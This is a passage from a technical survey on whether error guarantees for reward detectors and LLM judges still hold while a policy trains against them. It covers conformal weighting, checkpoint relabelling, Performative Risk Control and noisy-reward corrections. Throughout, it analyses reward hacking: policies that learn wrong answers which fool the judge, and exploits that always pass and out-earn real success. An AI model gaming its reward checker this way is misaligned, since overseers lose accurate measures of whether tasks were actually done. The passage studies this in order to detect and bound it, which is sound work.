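When the exact ratio isn't available, for instance because the prompts have changed as well as the policy, the developer can train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input probability *p* of being new, the estimated ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*), after correcting for the number of examples of each kind. Where old inputs are scarce, *p* is close to 1, and a tiny error in *p* can change the ratio greatly. For example, a change from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the ratio from 99 to 999. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that a classifier with a small error in *p* can still produce weights that are arbitrarily far off. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, likewise warn that weighted conformal prediction can fall well short of its target when the ratio has no upper limit or has to be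 learned.

This problem is worse for text because old and new answers can differ in many irrelevant ways. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, a 2026 workshop paper by Noh, Lee and colleagues, calls this information overload. A classifier can separate old answers from new ones by topic or phrasing, which makes the weights vary widely even when neither affects the judge's mistakes. The simulation study of single calibration sets contains a similar case with only five input variables. One estimated ratio was inaccurate mostly in directions that didn't affect the scores, so average coverage barely fell. But its largest weight was 36, and the safety margin for a high-probability guarantee rose to 20 percentage points, twice the error target.

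Noh and colleagues propose reducing each answer to a short description of the features that explain the judge's errors, and weighting by how common each description has become. This makes the ratios far more stable, but it adds the assumption that answers with the same description are as likely to be correct under the new policy as under the old one. Training against a judge tends to weaken this assumption, because the policy can learn to write wrong answers that match the description of good ones. If it does, the error rate will rise but the weights won't change.

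Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) use the method during reinforcement learning in *Range-GRPO*. They label answers from the policy once, before training on unlabelled prompts begins. At each later step, they generate fresh answers, re-estimate the weights, and compute an interval that should contain each answer's true reward 90% of the time. The policy then learns by comparing the intervals, and wide intervals count for less.

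On a synthetic task with a small model, where the true rewards were known, the intervals contained the true reward 93% of the time. This is encouraging because the policy was changing throughout. But the figure is an average over all of training, so coverage could have been lower near the end. All eight training methods in the comparison used the same weighting and had coverage of 93% to 94%, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weighting contributed. Coverage also doesn't distinguish rewards that are too high from those that are too low, so it doesn't bound the false positive rate. On real benchmarks outside mathematics, for which the training set had no labels, the method averaged 56.6% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for the best alternative without those labels.

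### Outputs that the old policy never produced

Weighting can only change how much each existing label counts. If the starting policy never produces a particular answer, that answer's likelihood ratio is undefined and it has no label to weight. Language models usually give every possible text some tiny probability, so the ratio exists in theory, but a finite calibration set may still contain no example of that answer.

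For example, suppose the policy that learned to answer only "Thought Process:" gave this answer once in 100,000 attempts before training and 94% of the time afterward. The answer's likelihood ratio is then 94,000, but a calibration set of 300 failures would almost certainly not include it. The 300 labelled answers would have an average weight of about 0.06, because they represent only the remaining 6% of the new policy's output.

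If the judge rejected all 300 answers and the developer rescales these weights to add up to 1, the estimated false positive rate is zero, even though the judge accepts most of what the policy now writes. An average weight far from 1 before rescaling is a warning sign, because with exact ratios the average should be close to 1.

Weighted conformal prediction avoids the mistake because it includes the new answer's weight. That answer would have more than 99.9% of the total weight, so no finite threshold would meet the target and the policy would receive no reward for it. Conformal Policy Control would stop the policy from using most such answers. If a cap of 2 left the policy's other answers unchanged, this one would fall from 94% of its output to about 1 answer in 3,000.

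Both responses keep the error low by refusing unfamiliar outputs, so they would also refuse correct answers of a new kind. A robot that discovers a better way to put the mug on the shelf would get no reward for it, or would rarely be allowed to use it, until someone labelled runs from the new policy.

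## Can error rates be remeasured and corrected during training?

Old labels provide little information about outputs that the earlier policy rarely produced, so a more direct approach is to label new outputs. The developer pauses training, saves the current policy as a checkpoint, and has people label a sample of its outputs. These outputs all come from one fixed policy, so the binomial bound applies again.

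The new certificate covers only that checkpoint. If the developer deploys the checkpoint unchanged, the guarantee holds as long as the tasks and surroundings stay the same. If training continues, the next update produces a policy that nobody has tested.

### The cost of fresh labels

Suppose the developer wants to show, at each of 20 checkpoints, that the kitchen robot receives its reward in at most 1% of failed runs. For 95% confidence in all 20 certificates together, each can have at most a 5%/20, or 0.25%, chance of being wrong.

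| What the developer certifies | Labelled failures per checkpoint | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, chosen in advance | 299 | 299 |
| 20 checkpoints, each with 95% confidence | 299 | 5,980 |
| 20 checkpoints, with 95% confidence in all | 597 | 11,940 |
| The same, if the true rate is 0.5% | about 4,100 | about 82,000 |

The first three rows assume that the robot never receives a reward for a labelled failure. A detector with a true error rate of 0.5% would classify all 597 failures correctly only 5% of the time. The last row therefore allows some errors and gives each checkpoint an 80% chance of passing.

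The joint guarantee holds even if the results at one checkpoint influence later training, because the developer fixes each policy before drawing the sample used to test it. But if the robot fails in only 5% of its runs, collecting 597 failures at a single checkpoint takes about 12,000 runs.

A fresh sample already contains the current mix of failures, so the developer can treat the whole rule as one detector. Getting the same 1% bound by testing the three detectors separately would take 2,124 negatives per detector at each checkpoint, or 127,440 across all detectors and checkpoints.

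### Between checkpoints, and after a change of threshold

Low error rates at two checkpoints don't guarantee a low error rate between them. With Egashira and colleagues' near-miss checker, the false positive rate reached almost 100% within about 50 steps, so a developer who tested every 100 steps could have not noticed the rise until it was over.

Limiting how far the policy moves from a checkpoint bounds how often false satisfaction occurs. If it occurs in at most 1% of the checkpoint's runs, it occurs in at most 2% of the runs of any policy within 0.0039 nats of that checkpoint. Choosing the better of two outputs can move a policy about fifty times as far, so most training would soon exceed this limit.

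If a new sample shows too many false positives, the developer can raise the detector's threshold until the bound is back below 1%. This works for the frozen checkpoint because a stricter threshold changes which runs earn the reward but not the runs themselves. Once training resumes, though, the policy learns from the new reward. Failures that score above the new threshold still earn that reward, so training makes them more common, and the policy's runs no longer match the data used to choose the threshold.

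### Performative Risk Control

Predictions are performative when acting on them changes the outcomes they are about. A bank's approval rule, for example, changes how people fill in applications. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to choose a threshold with an error guarantee in this situation.

Let *R*(λ) be the average loss when threshold λ is in use and people have already responded to it. A higher λ is more cautious. The aim is to find a threshold for which *R*(λ) is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Ordinary calibration estimates something different, namely the loss that a new threshold would have on data from the old one. The procedure allows for the difference by moving in small steps:

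1. Start with a threshold so strict that the loss is zero, such as one that never pays a reward.
2. Put it into use and label a fresh sample of what happens.
3. For each lower threshold, take the average loss it would have on that sample. Add a margin for sampling error, and add τ times the distance from the current threshold.
4. Move to the lowest threshold at which this total is at most α, then return to step 2. Stop when the next move would be very small.

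Suppose α is 5%, τ is 0.5, and the current threshold is 0.90. At a threshold of 0.86, the estimated error rate on current data is 1.5% and the sampling margin is 1 percentage point. The last term adds 0.5 × 0.04, or 2 points. The total is 4.5%, which is below α, so the move is allowed.

The guarantee requires a limit on how strongly the data respond to changes in the threshold. For a loss of 0 or 1, moving the threshold in use by some distance must change the error rate measured at any fixed threshold by at most γ times that distance. The developer must choose τ to be at least γ. The data's response to a move then adds no more error than step 3 set aside, so the error rate stays at or below α. Dividing δ among the maximum number of rounds extends this to every threshold the procedure uses. With the same probability, the final threshold is also not much stricter than necessary.

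Li and colleagues tested the procedure on credit applications, with simulated responses from applicants. Each applicant could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 and did so whenever this would secure automatic approval. The loss counted automatic approvals of applicants who later fell seriously behind on payments. The target for this loss was 30%, with 2,000 labels per round and 90% confidence.

The researchers calculated that γ was at most 1.38 in this simulation. The final error rate met the target when τ was at least 1.38, and also at some smaller values, including 0.5. As τ fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the share of runs that ended outside the intended range rose above the permitted 10%. Larger values of τ were safer but took more rounds.

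### Does a policy in training meet the limit?

The condition assumes that the threshold alone determines the data, but a policy's outputs also depend on how long it has trained. If the threshold stays fixed, the condition permits no change in the data, because γ × 0 is zero for any γ. A policy that trains for another 100 steps against the same threshold can still change a great deal, which breaks the condition.

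The procedure cannot correct such drift, because it only lowers the threshold. If a fresh sample shows that the error rate has risen above the target, the procedure keeps the current threshold and stops.

A developer could in principle restore the condition by training a new policy from the same starting point for each threshold and labelling its outputs only after training. Chance would still affect the results, since runs that differ only in their random seed can end very differently.

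The policy could also respond far too strongly to a change in the threshold. Suppose a wrong answer scores 0.88. A policy trained with a threshold of 0.89 gets no reward for that answer and rarely gives it, while a policy trained with 0.87 learns to give it almost every time. Moving the training threshold by 0.02 therefore raises the error rate measured at 0.87 from near 0% to near 100%, so γ is about 50. With a target of 5%, no step could be longer than 0.05/50 = 0.001. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.9 would take at least 100 complete training runs, each with its own labels.

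Performative Risk Control suits a system whose users change their behaviour only slightly when the rules change slightly, but training against a detector can turn a small rule change into a large change in behaviour.

### Correcting the reward instead of bounding it

A developer who knows the error rates can also leave the verdicts unchanged and adjust the reward so that it is right on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for language models.

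Let *r* be the true reward, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let ρ₀ be the false positive rate and ρ₁ the miss rate. If errors are random, a failure earns ρ₀ on average and a success earns 1 − ρ₁. One formula covers both cases:

E[observed reward | *r*] = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)*r*.

Solving for *r* gives a corrected reward whose average equals the true one:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

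In the kitchen robot's first 1,000 runs, ρ₀ was 5% and ρ₁ was 10%. A rewarded run therefore gets a corrected reward of 0.95/0.85 = 1.118, and an unrewarded run gets −0.05/0.85 = −0.059. Successes average 0.9 × 1.118 − 0.1 × 0.059 = 1, and failures average 0.05 × 1.118 − 0.95 × 0.059 = 0. The average observed reward of 0.56 becomes (0.56 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.60, which is the true success rate.

The correction fixes the average but not individual verdicts. The 20 failures that the detectors accepted still earn 1.118 each, and the probability of false satisfaction is unchanged. The correction also amplifies random variation, by a factor that grows without limit as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1.

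Cai and colleagues also propose a second version that needs only the miss rate, ρ₁. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted answer's log-probability by ρ₁ and that of a rejected answer by −(1 − ρ₁). With a miss rate of 20%, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, so a correct answer's weight averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the false positive rate is 10%, a wrong answer's weight averages −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and correct ones become more likely because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

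### Estimating misses during training

The miss rate can change as the policy does, so Cai and colleagues estimate it at every step. A rule-based program checks all the answers. A small language-model verifier called TinyV then re-examines a random 10% of those the program rejected, in what they call an appeal.

Suppose the program accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. TinyV re-examines 60 of the rejected answers and finds 10 of them correct. Scaling up by ten gives 100 misses, so the estimated miss rate is 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. The new running estimate is 90% of the previous one plus 10% of the latest, which smooths out chance variation.

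The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Program only | Language-model judge only | Program with appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
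| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the program alone. Rewarding successful appeals without correcting the gradient lowered accuracy for three of the four models. One possible reason is that, with appeals, an answer passes if either checker accepts it, so TinyV's false positives are rewarded too.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting errors. Both corrections only shift or stretch the same two reward values, so an accepted answer still gets a higher reward than a rejected one. GRPO's normalisation within each group cancels the correction completely, so Cai and colleagues leave it out of their corrected runs. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out the normalisation.

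More seriously for anyone worried about false satisfaction, the estimate never measures false positives, because it assumes that every answer the program accepts is correct and that TinyV's verdicts are right. If the policy finds wrong answers that fool TinyV, the estimate counts each one as a correct answer that the program rejected. To measure the false positive rate, people would have to check accepted answers at every stage, which brings back the cost of fresh labels.

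### When errors depend on the output

The derivation assumes one false positive rate for all failures, but the kitchen robot was rewarded in 2% of the runs where the mug was off the shelf and in 14% of those with a cracked glass. With the overall rate of 5%, the average corrected reward is (0.02 − 0.05)/0.85 = −0.04 for a mug failure and (0.14 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.11 for a glass failure, when both should be zero. The robot still gets a higher average reward for cracking the glass than for misplacing the mug.

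An exploit that always passes is worse. Its corrected reward is

(1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁),

which is above 1 whenever the checker misses any successes. A real success earns exactly 1 on average, so the exploit pays better than doing the task. In the kitchen it would earn 1.118.

Remeasuring the error rates doesn't help. Suppose the exploit spreads until ρ₀ reaches 52% while ρ₁ stays at 10%. The exploit's corrected reward rises to 0.48/0.38 = 1.26, while a success still earns 1 on average. The correction penalises ordinary failures more heavily, but it can't distinguish the exploit from a success because both receive the same verdict. Once the two rates add up to 1 or more, the formula no longer applies.

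Cai and colleagues express the problem as a covariance. Among equally correct answers, the correction leaves a bias if the checker's verdict is correlated with the direction the answer pushes the policy. They recommend making the checker more robust or modelling its reliability for different kinds of answer.

They also tested errors that depended on an answer's format, with a miss rate of 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Training without a correction lowered a small model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. But the false positive rate was 20% for every format, and a scrambling function determined which wrong answers passed. No simple feature of an answer made it pass reliably, so the policy had little to exploit. The test supports the correction when miss rates vary by format, but it doesn't cover exploitable false positives, which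 have ruined training runs.

### Conformal quantities inside the training objective

Several methods from 2026 use the output of conformal prediction in training. Their guarantees usually apply to something other than the trained policy, although the word "conformal" can suggest that the policy is covered.

In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a long, repetitive response scores 20 and a better one scores 8. The group average is 9, so GRPO strongly encourages the first response and slightly discourages the second. The paper's reward model gives an interval for each response's reward as well as a single score, and training gives less weight to responses with wide intervals.

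With the new method, a wide interval would reduce the long response's influence to almost nothing. But the formula still subtracts the plain group average, so the better response would remain below average and training would still discourage it. The method also relies on the reward model being uncertain when it is wrong, so an exploit with a high score and a narrow interval would keep its full weight.

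The theorem guarantees that the interval contains a new response's true rating with probability at least 1 − α, if that response is exchangeable with the calibration data. Those data are a held-out fifth of the training portion of a fixed set of rated responses. Responses that a changing policy writes are not exchangeable with them, and the theorem does not cover the trained policy itself. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during training could make the intervals unreliable. Their main experiments evaluate the reward model on fixed datasets, where it predicted ratings more accurately than the alternatives on the half of responses where its uncertainty was lowest.

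The same is true of *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which weights each comparison between two answers by which conformal sets the answers belong to. Trained models improved by 0.3 to 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, with GPT-4o as the judge. The coverage guarantee applies to the sets and does not bound how often the resulting policy gives a bad answer.

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models*, apply conformal ideas to the size of each update. Training methods often ignore any further gain from an answer once its probability has changed by more than a set amount. This method sets that limit from the changes seen in recent steps, aiming for a share α of answers to fall outside it. The actual share is at most

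α + 2ε + 2*D*,

where ε is the error from using recorded changes in place of their true distribution, and *D* is the drift between recent steps and the current one. With α at 10%, ε at 2% and *D* at 5%, the limit is 24%. The bound covers a policy in training because it includes the drift explicitly. But it limits only how often updates are unusually large, and a reward can be wrong for an answer whose probability has barely changed.

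### A guarantee that does reach the trained policy

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, prove a result about the policy itself. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons between responses without a separate reward model. The method has four steps:

1. Train a pilot policy on some of the labelled comparisons.
2. Use other labelled comparisons to build conformal sets of plausible outcomes, such as "the first response wins" or "either could win".
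3. Convert each set into a range for the difference between the two responses' true rewards.
4. Train the final policy on new, unlabelled pairs of responses, assuming the worst case within each range.

This makes the policy less extreme. Step 2 has its own error level γ, which must be smaller than the target α for the ranges. If the set contains a single winner and γ is less than half of α, the objective favours a winning probability of 1 − γ/α instead of pushing it towards 100%. For example, this probability is 90% when α is 30% and γ is 3%. If either response could win, the objective favours treating them equally.

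The first guarantee is that, for a new comparison from the same distribution as the calibration data, the range contains the true reward difference with probability at least 1 − α. This also requires people's choices to follow the assumed formula relating rewards to preferences. If that formula is off by an average of Δ in total variation, the permitted error rises from α to α(1 + Δ/γ).

The second guarantee limits how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible policy, measured by average true reward minus a KL penalty. The bound holds with high probability and combines the limits of the model being trained, the width of the conformal ranges, and the error from a finite number of unlabelled pairs. The prompts must come from the same distribution as before, but the policy's responses may differ from those in the data.

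The proof accounts for this change in responses with a coefficient that multiplies the whole bound. The coefficient compares a policy's reward errors on responses that the policy or the best policy would write with its errors on the comparisons in the data. The theorem requires the coefficient to be finite, but it can still be large enough to make the bound useless if policies can produce convincing answers unlike anything in the data. A developer can't normally calculate the coefficient because its definition contains the true rewards. A weaker KL penalty also loosens the bound, since the penalty's weight appears in the denominator.

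More unlabelled data can't remove all of the shortfall. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which the conservative ranges leave a permanent bias, and in their simulations the shortfall also levelled off above zero. With an 8-billion-parameter model on real rankings of six responses, the conformal sets were 2.8% smaller on average than with ordinary DPO. Accuracy on pairs was almost the same (66.6% compared with 66.5%).

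This guarantee bounds the shortfall in average reward, but a developer who relies on a composite reward such as the kitchen rule needs to know how often the rule accepts a failure. The guarantee also covers only training on a fixed set of comparisons, where no detector scores the policy's new outputs. Liu and colleagues leave training on such outputs to future work.
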